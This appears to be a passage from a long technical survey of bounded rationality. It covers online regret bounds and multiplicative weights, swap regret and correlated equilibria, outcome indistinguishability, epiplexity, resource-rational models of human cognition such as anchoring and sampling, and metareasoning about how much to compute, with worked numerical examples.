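PAC learning assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution and that some rule in the class is right. Regret analysis makes neither assumption. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner chooses one of $N$ alternatives and then sees the losses of all of them. The losses lie between 0 and 1 and may follow any pattern. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single alternative.

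The multiplicative-weights rule gives every alternative a weight of 1 at the start. After each round it changes them according to

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of alternative $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The learner then chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Without randomness, an opponent could predict every choice and make it lose. With ten alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the learner would lose 10,000 while some alternative lost at most 1,000.

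To bound the regret, consider the sum of the weights. Its logarithm starts at $\ln N$. In every round it falls by at least $\eta$ times the learner's expected loss, less a correction of at most $\eta^2/8$. At the end, the sum is still at least the weight of the best alternative, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that alternative lost $L^*$ in total. Rearranging gives

$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} = \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} \quad\text{when } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln N}{T}}$$

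For ten alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.043 and the regret is at most 107, or about 0.011 per round. The weights have the same form as the generalised posterior in the previous section, where the learning rate had no natural value. Here the regret bound determines one, because the range of the losses and the number of rounds are known.

Because of the logarithm, a million alternatives would raise the bound to only about 0.026 per round, but the learner would have to update a million weights. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren showed in 2016 that a learner with $N$ alternatives generally needs about $\sqrt{N}$ steps to achieve low regret, even with a device that instantly names the best alternative so far. In 2023, Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein proved that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ memory is necessary and sufficient for low regret against an opponent who sees the learner's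 past choices.

*Memory–Batch Tradeoffs in Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) studied a learner that sees only the result of its own choice and can revise its plan only between batches of trials. An example is a doctor picking a dose from a continuous range. With very little memory and one quantity to choose, near-optimal regret over $T$ trials takes about $T^{1/3}$ batches, or 100 for a million trials. With unlimited memory, about $\log\log T$ batches are enough, only a handful.

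Low regret can also be the wrong goal when the learner's choices influence an opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma of the game-theory section, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 3 points a round. The learner's regret is measured against what defecting would have earned if the opponent's moves had stayed the same, which is 4. A low-regret learner must therefore end up defecting nearly all the time, but tit for tat then defects too, and the learner earns about 1. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed "policy regret", which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to different choices. No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent, but some can against opponents with short memories.

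### How low-regret players reach equilibrium

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, allows players' moves to depend on a shared signal. At a traffic light, each driver does best to obey because the others do. Formally, the signal draws a combination of moves from a distribution $p$ and tells each player only their own. It is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every pair of moves $s_i$ and $s_i'$,

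$$\sum_{s_{-i}} p(s_i, s_{-i})\,\big[u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i})\big] \le 0$$

These conditions are linear in $p$, so a computer can find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. In a Nash equilibrium, players must also choose independently. That condition isn't linear, and finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium without a signal or any central calculation. Let $p$ be the share of rounds in which each combination of moves occurred. The sum above is then what player $i$ would have gained per round by switching to $s_i'$ in every round where they played $s_i$. A player has low swap regret if they would not have gained much from any such replacement rule. If all players have low swap regret, their record of play is close to a correlated equilibrium.

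Multiplicative weights doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on half of all days and the train on the rest, and both always take 30 minutes. Cycling would have taken 20 minutes on the bus days and 40 on the train days. Every fixed choice also averages 30 minutes, so the commuter's ordinary regret is zero. But cycling instead of taking the bus would have saved ten minutes on half the days. Players with low ordinary regret reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it.

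Older methods needed about $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring swap regret below $\varepsilon$ per round. In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein, and separately Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich, reduced this to $(\log N)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$. Their method runs several low-regret learners at different speeds and averages their choices. While a slow learner keeps its choice fixed, the next faster learner does nearly as well as the best replacement for that choice. The possible gains from swapping at the different speeds therefore add up to little more than 1, so with ten learners the average gain is little more than 0.1.

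Each added learner multiplies the number of rounds, so high accuracy requires very many of them. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with all constants set to 1, the new bound improves on the old one only when there are more than about four trillion alternatives. Dagan and colleagues proved that some such increase in rounds is unavoidable. Still, games with many moves easily have more strategies than that, and Peng and Rubinstein obtained a polynomial-time method for finding approximate correlated equilibria of such games at any fixed accuracy.

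### Forecasts that pass limited tests

Instead of comparing a forecaster with alternatives, one can ask whether limited tests can distinguish its forecasts from reality. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced this standard in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021). Suppose a hospital gives each patient $i$ a probability $\tilde p_i$ of falling ill. Let $o_i^*$ be what really happens and $\tilde o_i$ an imaginary outcome drawn with probability $\tilde p_i$. The forecasts succeed if every test $A$ in a chosen family satisfies

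$$\big|\Pr[A(i, o_i^*) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

For example, the hospital might forecast a 10% risk for everyone, although the true risk is 18% for smokers and 2% for the equally numerous non-smokers. A test that counts sick patients gives 10% both in reality and in the imaginary outcomes, so it detects no error. But sick smokers make up 9% of all patients in reality and only 5% in the imaginary outcomes, so the forecasts fail a test that counts them if $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

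When the forecasts fail a test, the hospital can repair them by adjusting those for the patients the test picks out. Each repair of a suitable size reduces the forecasts' mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least $\varepsilon^2$. If every forecast starts at 50%, that distance is at most 0.25 to begin with, so 625 repairs are enough however many patients there are. But finding a test that the forecasts fail can be a hard learning problem.

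Tests may also use the forecasts, run the program on other patients, or inspect its code. Dwork and colleagues gave evidence that forecasts are much harder to produce if they must pass tests that can run the program on other patients. They concluded that auditors should be able to run a forecasting system on cases they choose, not just see its past forecasts. A related standard for mathematical claims replaces the tests with polynomial-time traders that bet against the forecasts.

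Forecasts can pass every polynomial-time test and still be far from the truth. Suppose half of the patients fall ill, and a pseudorandom function determines which ones. No polynomial-time test can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, so a forecast of 50% for everyone passes all the tests, although an ideal agent could predict every case.

### What a bounded observer can learn from data

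Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information for an observer in this position. They consider programs $P$ that can generate data and calculate their probabilities within a time limit $T$. The best one minimises the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data $X$ with its help:

$$P^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{P}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}$$

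The length $|P^*|$ is the epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can find. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer.

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's ordinary entropy, the kind used in rational inattention, is at most 256 bits, because calculation can never increase it. Calculation can increase time-bounded entropy, however, since nearly all of the million bits look random to a polynomial-time observer. The output's epiplexity is close to that of plain noise.

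Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. They compared three rules, and the programs that generated the data were almost equally short. The model quickly learned all there was to learn under the first rule, but made no progress under the second, which is known for its chaotic behaviour. Under the third, it kept improving as training continued, which indicates high epiplexity.

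Another experiment trained models on records of chess games. The data was harder to predict when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them, but the models learned more structure. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power. An ideal observer would get the same total information from either order.

Epiplexity is hard to measure exactly because nobody can search all programs. The simplest estimate uses the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This heuristic estimate is usually several times larger than a more rigorous one, though the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues also say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task. Their theorem on how large epiplexity can get proves only logarithmic growth with the size of the data, far less than their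 experiments suggest for natural data.

### What the ideal had hidden

An ideal learner can search any class of rules, so it doesn't matter how the rules are written. For a bounded learner, the form of the answer affects how much computation learning takes. The learner in the medical example can predict well with thousands of clauses even if nobody can quickly find the three-term rule behind them. A designer who asks such a learner for a short, readable rule may be asking for something much harder than accurate predictions.

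Valiant limited the learner's computation but not the computation used to generate its examples, so the learner must succeed even on distributions that no computer could sample in a reasonable time. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, studied what happens if an efficient process has to generate the examples. They found a class of rules that takes exponentially many examples to learn under Valiant's definition but can be learned in polynomial time under this weaker one. The rules differ only on a set of points that an efficient process almost always misses, apart from a limited number that it can store, so the learner only has to memorise the examples it sees.

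A similar result holds for learners that face an opponent in every round. Limiting the opponent can make success possible where the ideal standard rules it out. The designer then has to make sure the agent won't meet a stronger opponent, because the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

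## Deriving the method from the budget: cognitive science

Unlike learning theorists, who can choose the machine their learner runs on, psychologists study a mind that already exists and must infer how it works from what people do. Infinitely many mental procedures could produce the same behaviour. Many cognitive scientists have narrowed the possibilities by assuming that the mind is well suited to its tasks. At first they mostly ignored the time and computation that thinking requires, but later they took them into account.

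### From the best answer to the best procedure

John Anderson's rational analysis, from 1990, begins with the task. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) lists its six steps: the psychologist specifies the goal, models the environment, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, derives the best behaviour, checks it against the evidence, and starts again if the predictions are off. In Anderson's account of memory, for example, the chance that someone will need a memory again depends on how often and how recently they have used it. A system that first searches the memories most likely to be needed, and stops when further search isn't worth the effort, should be quickest to retrieve those used often and recently, which fits how people recall.

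Rational analysis can also explain some apparent mistakes, such as the gambler's fallacy, by showing that people's habits suit an environment different from the laboratory. It can't explain errors caused by a lack of time or memory, because its third step leaves out most limits on both.

Resource-rational analysis asks for the best procedure that a given mind can run, instead of the best behaviour. For a brain $B$ in an environment $E$, and leaving out some details of Lieder and Griffiths' notation, the procedure is

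$$h^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{h \in H_B}\; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h, E] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]$$

$H_B$ is the set of procedures the brain can carry out, and $u$ is the value of the resulting decision or belief. The cost is the value of what else the person could have done with the same time and mental resources. Unlike the cost in rational inattention, it covers calculation as well as information. The standard comes from bounded optimality in artificial intelligence, which the next section covers.

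An analysis of how people estimate an unknown number might go like this:

1. *Task.* Report a number as close as possible to the true one.
2. *Operations.* The mind can make a small random change to its current guess and judge which of two guesses is more plausible.
3. *Costs.* Each change takes a fixed amount of time.
4. *Derived procedure.* Keep changing the guess until the next change would save less error than it costs in time.
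5. *Test.* Vary the penalties for errors and delay, and see whether people stop when the model predicts.
6. *Revision.* If they don't, change the assumed task, operations or costs and derive the procedure again.

In Stigler's theory of search, the shopper has to solve the optimisation problem. In Lieder and Griffiths's theory, evolution, development and learning solve it, so a person only has to carry out the resulting procedure, which may be very simple.

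### How many samples to think with

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and everything they know implies a probability of 0.7 that the bridge is faster. An ideal agent always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time. A sampling agent imagines one possible state of the traffic, drawn according to its probability, and takes whichever route is faster in it. If such an agent picks the likelier option with probability $q$, and that option is right with probability $p$, its accuracy is

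$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

With one sample, $q = 0.7$ and the accuracy is $0.49 + 0.09 = 58\%$. With the majority of three samples, $q = 0.784$ and the accuracy is about 61%.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* how many samples are worth the time they take. The table applies their reasoning to the driver's belief of 0.7, assuming that each sample takes one second, a right choice earns a point and a wrong choice loses none.

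| Samples per decision | Accuracy | Points per hour if acting takes 10 seconds | Points per hour if acting takes 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 180 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 190 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 61% | 170 | 21.4 |
| 7 | 65% | 138 | 21.9 |
| 100 | 70% | 23 | 12.6 |

When acting is quick, an agent that uses one sample per decision earns about eight times as much as one that uses a hundred, although it gets a larger share of its decisions wrong. Seven samples are best when acting takes 100 seconds.

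An agent usually doesn't know in advance how strongly its beliefs will favor one option. If every probability is equally likely, one sample gives an average accuracy of 67%, three give 70% and the full belief gives 75%, so most of the benefit comes from the first sample. Vul and colleagues found that if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. Their conclusion also held for choices among up to 32 options, though the best number of samples grew faster in those cases as sampling took less time.

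People sometimes behave as if they used very few samples. In one categorisation experiment, the share of participants who put each new object in a category closely matched the average over all possible rules, weighted by each rule's posterior probability. But each participant's answers seemed to follow only one or a few rules. When people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer was close to the Bayesian one, while individual answers varied about as widely as the posterior. However, people might also give such varied answers if they could remember only two or three baking times and had no full distribution to sample from.

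The theory predicts that people will take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this using 25 published studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. They measured the stakes as how much more a participant could gain by always choosing the more likely outcome than by choosing each outcome as often as it occurred. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81. However, they did not observe the samples but calculated their number from how consistently people chose the more likely outcome. The result is therefore better evidence that people choose more consistently as the stakes rise than that they do so by taking more samples.

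The calculation also assumes that people can draw each sample from the correct posterior in a fixed amount of time. This can't be true in general for Cooper's networks, which encode logical formulas. Once the agent learns that a formula holds, any sample from the posterior is a solution to the formula, so drawing one sample can be as hard as solving 3-SAT.

### Anchoring as stopping early

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Participants who saw a higher number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, called an anchor, and adjust it too little.

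Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, derived this pattern from a mind that can't draw a perfect sample but can move towards one. The mind runs a short Markov chain like those statisticians use, starting at the anchor. The best number of adjustments is

$$t^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_t\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat x_t - x|\,\big] + \gamma t$$

where $x$ is the true value, $\hat x_t$ is the estimate after $t$ adjustments and $\gamma$ is the time cost of each one.

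As a simplified example, suppose the anchor is 20 minutes from the best estimate and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance. If the penalty is one point per minute of error and one point per adjustment, the best plan is to stop after seven adjustments, about 4.2 minutes short, because an eighth would remove only 0.8 minutes of error. If the penalty per adjustment is two points, the best plan is to stop after four, about 8.2 minutes short. In both cases the estimate is still biased towards the anchor, because another adjustment would add a larger penalty than it removed.

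Lieder's model reproduces ten known features of anchoring, but those results were already known when the model was built, so new predictions are a better test. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) varied the penalties for time and error separately. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten past departure times and the moment a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger would leave. Depending on the condition, they lost 30 points per second, ten points per unit of error, both or neither. They could take as long as they liked in every condition.

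One experiment had 24 participants after exclusions, and they made their own starting guesses. The other had 43, who first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a suggested time. The table shows how far participants' answers in both experiments moved from the starting point towards the actual departure time.

| What lost points | Own starting guess | Suggested starting time |
|---|---|---|
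| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Delay | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As predicted, people adjusted their estimates more when errors lost them points and less when delays lost them points. Penalising errors increased adjustment even from a suggested anchor, whereas earlier experiments that paid people for accuracy had usually failed to reduce that kind of bias.

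Each departure time was partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100%, and the percentages don't show how far people fell short of the ideal. The useful evidence is the differences between conditions, but many theories in which people try harder when the effort is worthwhile predict differences in the same directions. Lieder and colleagues point out that, with only two levels of each cost, they can't tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

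### Deciding what to look at and what to ignore

A stronger test is to derive a procedure that nobody has proposed and then look for it in people. In the Mouselab task, participants choose among several bets on an event, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They know the probability of each colour but have to click on a cell to see what a bet pays if a particular colour is drawn. Lieder and Griffiths describe a program that searches for the strategy with the best trade-off between winnings and effort.

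When the stakes were low and one colour was very probable, the program found a strategy new to psychologists. Someone using it checks only the bets' payoffs for the most probable colour and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. A follow-up experiment found that people used this strategy in the problems for which it was optimal.

Looking only at the payoff for the most likely colour works because the other colours hardly affect a bet's expected value. Suppose one colour has a probability of 85%, three others have 5% each, and the payoffs are independent and equally variable. The likely colour's payoff then accounts for 99% of the variance in expected value. If all four colours were equally probable, it would account for only 25%, and someone who looked at nothing else would often choose badly.

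People come fairly close to the derived optimum in planning too. According to Lieder and Griffiths, experiments by Callaway, Lieder and their colleagues found that people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, but their planning steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Apparently, many departures from the optimal strategy reduce performance only slightly. This limits what the method can reveal, because when several procedures score almost equally well, little pushes evolution or learning toward the best one.

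The theory has also identified cases where people think too much, although critics of human judgment have more often complained that they think too little. When people judge whether more dots are moving left or right and earn points for speed as well as accuracy, they collect more evidence than they should.

The same analysis applies to which variables a person represents. Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman calculated in 2015 that a reasoner with limited resources should often ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables. Their model explains why people overlook alternative causes more often when predicting what will happen than when working out why something happened.

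Memory also seems to be adjustable. Van den Berg and Ma argued in 2018 that models fit people's performance with different numbers of items better when memory's total resources depend on costs and benefits than when they are fixed. The 2025 test by Caplin, Martin and colleagues, described in the section on rational inattention, gives similar evidence for most of its tasks.

### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

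In the table of sampling agents, seven samples were best when acting took 100 times as long as taking one sample. Someone who takes ten seconds to act and uses seven samples is close to optimal if each sample takes a tenth of a second, but takes too many samples if each takes a full second. A psychologist who can choose the sampling time after seeing the data can make this person look close to optimal in either case. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, mention the general worry that, without clear constraints, everything could be explained as optimal in some form.

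Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the danger and say that modellers should measure limits independently, for instance with tests of processing speed or working memory. When that isn't possible, they say, modellers should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to. This is good advice, though they admit that modellers often still estimate the limits from the behaviour they want to explain. Some critics wanted to allow only limits on information capacity. Lieder and Griffiths replied that people are also limited in how much computation they can do with the information.

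Modellers can also adjust their assumptions about the environment. When the critics Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed to ordinary failures of memory, Lieder and Griffiths suggested that memory may be adapted to navigation and social life in the past, not to learning ten-digit numbers. This explanation is plausible, but its strength depends on independent evidence about that past environment.

They also say that the method couldn't prove that people are resource-rational, even if people were. Poor performance can come from tight limits, a bad procedure or both. A psychologist who assumes that the procedure is the best available can infer the limits, but the inference is wrong if people are using a bad procedure. The assumption is most useful for generating hypotheses, as it was with the betting strategy.

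### Who solves the harder problem?

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation doesn't make Bayesian models of the mind tractable. As Vul and colleagues summarise the argument, even adequate approximate inference in these models takes too much computation, so psychologists can't leave the algorithm for later. Dagum and Luby's result, described in the section on computing costs, supports this, because even roughly estimating a probability given evidence is NP-hard in general.

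Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples are enough for a good decision. That helps if each sample takes little computation, but in the worst case it takes a lot. Each step of a Markov chain like the one in the anchoring model is easy to compute, but the chain may need an enormous number of steps to get close to the posterior. The chain worked quickly in Lieder's examples because the distribution had one variable and one peak. A modeller who claims that people approximate should therefore identify what makes everyday problems easier than the worst case, such as sparse connections between variables, and check that those problems have this property.

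Lieder and Griffiths say that finding the best procedure is even less tractable than making ordinary decisions perfectly. They answer that evolution and learning have done most of the searching for good procedures. But those processes have limits too, so they expect people's procedures to be only roughly optimal, and they define a weaker standard for a person with limited information about the environment. Bhui and colleagues conclude that bounded optimality can be "an approximation at best", because agents would also have to think about how much to think.

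The psychologist also has to find the optimum, which is manageable for small laboratory tasks but not for most decisions in life. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) presents a formal framework in which forming memories is part of the decision problem. The framework lets a modeller split some large problems into stages and solve them one at a time. This makes the modeller's calculation easier but doesn't explain how a person would arrive at the same solution.

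### Heuristics without optimisation

Gerd Gigerenzer and others have long studied simple heuristics without deriving them from an optimisation problem. "Take-the-best" compares two options on the most reliable cue and moves to the next cue only if the first doesn't separate them. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally. These rules can beat methods that use more information, even when computation is unlimited. With 20 cues and 30 examples, a method that estimates a separate weight for every cue will fit a lot of noise in the data, while tallying has no weights to estimate. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) analysed 63 natural data sets and found that such heuristics make substantial progress in learning from only a few examples.

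A person who ignores information isn't necessarily saving effort, so a modeller who explains every shortcut by the effort it saves will sometimes be wrong. Bhui and colleagues describe a way to reconcile the two approaches by treating heuristics as approximations to Bayesian inference under extreme priors. Take-the-best suits an environment where one cue matters far more than the rest, and tallying suits one where the cues are about equally reliable. This explains when each rule should work, but someone who only wants a rule that predicts well in a familiar environment will often find it simpler to try a few heuristics on past cases than to derive the best one.

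### What the ideal had hidden

Comparing people with an ideal agent makes every departure look like a defect, even those that come from saving time and effort. The driver who acts on one sample chooses worse than an ideal agent each time, yet gets more decisions right in an hour than a driver who thinks longer. Training people to remove such errors could leave them worse off, so Lieder and Griffiths suggest teaching simple procedures that make good use of limited time. These procedures only have to work well on average over the situations a person normally meets, so they can still fail in particular cases. For example, a negotiator can open with an extreme number to exploit someone who adjusts only a little from it, even though that habit is sensible most of the time.

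Inferring what people want from what they do is also harder than the ideal suggests. In the anchoring example, someone who loses one point per minute of error and two points per adjustment stops after four adjustments. So does someone who loses half a point per minute of error and one point per adjustment, because only the ratio matters. From the answer alone, an observer therefore can't tell whether one person finds thinking twice as laborious as another does or cares half as much about being right. More time or a calculator might help in the first case but would make little difference in the second. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs a measure of effort that doesn't come from the same choices, such as the person's speed on a task where the stakes are known.

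## Deciding how much to think without an endless regress

In the cognitive scientists' theory, evolution and learning settle how much a person should think. An agent that must settle this itself faces the problem that Stigler's theory of search left open, because deciding how long to think also takes thought. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines a choice between $100 and a sum that is zero if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. An ideal agent knows at once which is better. A bounded agent could guess, or test the number on a computer. But it may not know how long the test takes, so it could look that up first, and before that it could consider whether to look it up at all.

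The economist John Conlisk used $P$ for the original problem and $F(P)$ for the same problem with the cost of thinking included. Solving $F(P)$ also takes thought, which leads to $F(F(P))$ and so on without end. Das (2006) notes in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that most researchers stop at $F(P)$ and assume that it is close enough.

### Valuing a computation by the decision it may change

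I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility with the cost of deliberation counted in. To do so step by step, the agent needs to know what each computation is worth. Decision theorists already valued an observation by how much it improves the choice that follows. According to *Selecting Computations* (2014), James Matheson extended this idea to computations in 1968, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later built it into artificial intelligence programs. If $\hat u(a)$ is the agent's estimate of the worth of option $a$ before a computation and $\hat u'(a)$ is its estimate afterwards, the computation's net value is

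$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat u'(a)\big] - \max_a \hat u(a) - \text{cost}$$

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 12 or 6 with equal probability. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that doesn't investigate takes A and gets 10. If it first works out what B is worth, it gets 12 half the time and takes A the other half, which averages 11. Investigating is therefore worth 1, so the agent should do it if the effort reduces its payoff by 0.5, but not if it reduces it by 1.5.

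If A were worth 13, the agent would learn just as much about B, but no answer could change its choice, so the computation would be worthless. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that choosing computations by how much uncertainty they remove is equivalent to choosing them by their value to the decision when the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. This equivalence does not hold for decisions in general. In Lipman's example, a number chosen at random has only about a 1 in 1,150 chance of being prime. Without testing the number, the agent should take the uncertain sum. Testing it first would add about nine cents to the agent's expected payoff.

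### Looking one step ahead

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out. Most metareasoning programs value each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This rule is quick to apply, but an agent that uses it may stop too soon. Suppose A is still worth 10, and B is worth 14 if it passes two independent checks and 4 otherwise. Each check has an even chance of success and lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3. After one success B is worth 9 on average, so the agent would still take A. A single check is therefore worth nothing, and an agent that looks only one step ahead never starts checking. An agent that makes the first check, and the second only if the first succeeds, gains 1 on average from better choices and loses 0.45 on average to the checks.

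The one-step rule can also pick the wrong place to start. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot in front of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase earns 2, jumping over a hole earns 1 and walking away earns 0. A mistake destroys the robot, so it acts only when it is certain. It has time for two of these tests:

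- *Is it inside a building?* "Yes" means a staircase, and "no" leaves all three possibilities.
- *Does a dropped object make a sound when it lands?* "Yes" leaves the staircase and the hole, and "no" leaves the hole and the canyon.
- *Can it walk around the gap?* "Yes" leaves the staircase and the hole, and "no" leaves all three.

When both answers to a test fit the true state, each is equally likely. Only the building test can settle the question by itself, so a robot following the one-step rule runs it first and earns 1/3 on average. It would earn 5/12 on average by dropping the object first, then running the building test if it hears a sound and the walking test if it doesn't.

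An agent can be right to lose more utility by thinking about a decision than the decision is worth. In the first example, suppose the only way to find out what B is worth uses up 0.4 per try and works half the time. Each try gains 0.5 on average, which is more than the 0.4 it uses, so the agent should keep trying even after losing 1.2 on three failures. *Selecting Computations* mentions that an optimal policy can even compute forever.

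The one-step rule can work well in practice. Russell and Wefald conceded in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that its assumption is "untenable in general". But their program for the board game Othello used the rule and soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way. It also examined significantly fewer positions.

Looking further ahead can take a lot of computation. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that can use the hours before dawn to improve its delivery routes in three cities and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six, it should give them all to the third city and save 4. Dividing the time optimally is NP-hard in general, but easy if each extra hour in a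 city saves no more than the one before. Choosing which of several options to examine is NP-hard even if each allows only one test with two possible results. The robot's problem, with many states and tests, is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all problems in NP.

A bounded agent can't in general meet Good's standard exactly, though Conitzer and Sandholm's results concern the worst case, and they did not mean them as an argument against metareasoning. The one-step rule ends the regress by ignoring its own computation time, which is reasonable only if the rule takes much less time to apply than the computations it chooses between.

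### A hierarchy that closes

Lipman wanted to know whether economists can consistently assume that a bounded agent chooses optimally among its ways of deciding. In his model, level 0 contains the actions, such as taking the $100. The agent is unsure what these are worth, so level 1 adds procedures for finding out, such as testing whether the number is prime. The agent may also not know how long these procedures take or whether its calculator can handle them, so level 2 adds ways to investigate that. The regress stops if it reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of learning more about those options.

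Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on don't always reach a fixed point. A procedure might run a level-1 computation, then a level-2 computation, and so on forever. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but the agent could use it once all the finite levels exist. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones and keeps going, as set theorists do with infinite numbers. Eventually the hierarchy is so long that no single procedure can draw on levels all the way up, so no new options appear. The finite levels are enough if the number of steps is limited, each step has finitely many possible results, and each step uses information from a limited number of levels. A real computer working to a deadline meets these conditions.

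The economist, not the agent, builds this hierarchy to list the agent's options and its beliefs about each. Lipman argues that the economist must then assume the agent picks whatever seems best to it, because nothing else would explain its choice. A bounded agent can therefore still choose optimally given its own beliefs.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it moves all the agent's limitations into its beliefs, and the theorem allows almost any beliefs. Someone who takes the $100 because they think computers are bad at arithmetic has chosen optimally in this sense. The proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point or how an agent's beliefs arise from the facts of its problem. Lipman points out that even the order of a list may affect those beliefs. In a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may not if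 the better one is in row 20,000. Also, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure. The theory doesn't tell a designer how long a program should think.

### Choosing the program instead of the thoughts

Russell and Subramanian have the designer optimise the program, so the agent doesn't have to optimise its thoughts. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with a probability for each. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

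$$l_{opt} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$. Time spent thinking, or thinking about thinking, affects $V$ only through what the agent does and when it does it. One program might include a supervisor that decides when to stop, and another might follow a fixed rule. The designer compares them by their results. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs. At least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

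Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a simple machine, a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. It uses recognition rules that differ in speed and accuracy. If the designer knows when the next letter will arrive, the best program runs the single most accurate rule that finishes in time. If the arrival time is uncertain, it may be better to run several rules, quicker ones first, and use the best answer available when the next letter arrives. In a simulation with 40 neural networks as the rules and about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

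Finding the exact optimum is much harder for larger classes of programs, so they also defined a weaker standard. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constants $k$ and $n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and all } n > n_0$$

Here $kM$ is a machine $k$ times faster than $M$, $n$ measures how complex the environment is, and $V^*$ is the program's worst result at that complexity. In sufficiently complex environments, the program running on the faster machine matches any rival running on $M$. The standard is weak if $k$ is enormous.

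### When the deadline is unknown

Suppose a designer has good programs for known deadlines, but the agent won't know its deadline. A doubling schedule runs the programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another, and keeps the best answer so far. If the deadline turns out to be 1,025 seconds, the schedule has to finish the 2,048-second program to be sure of matching a program made for exactly 1,025. By then it has used up to

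$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2{,}048 = 4{,}095 \text{ seconds}$$

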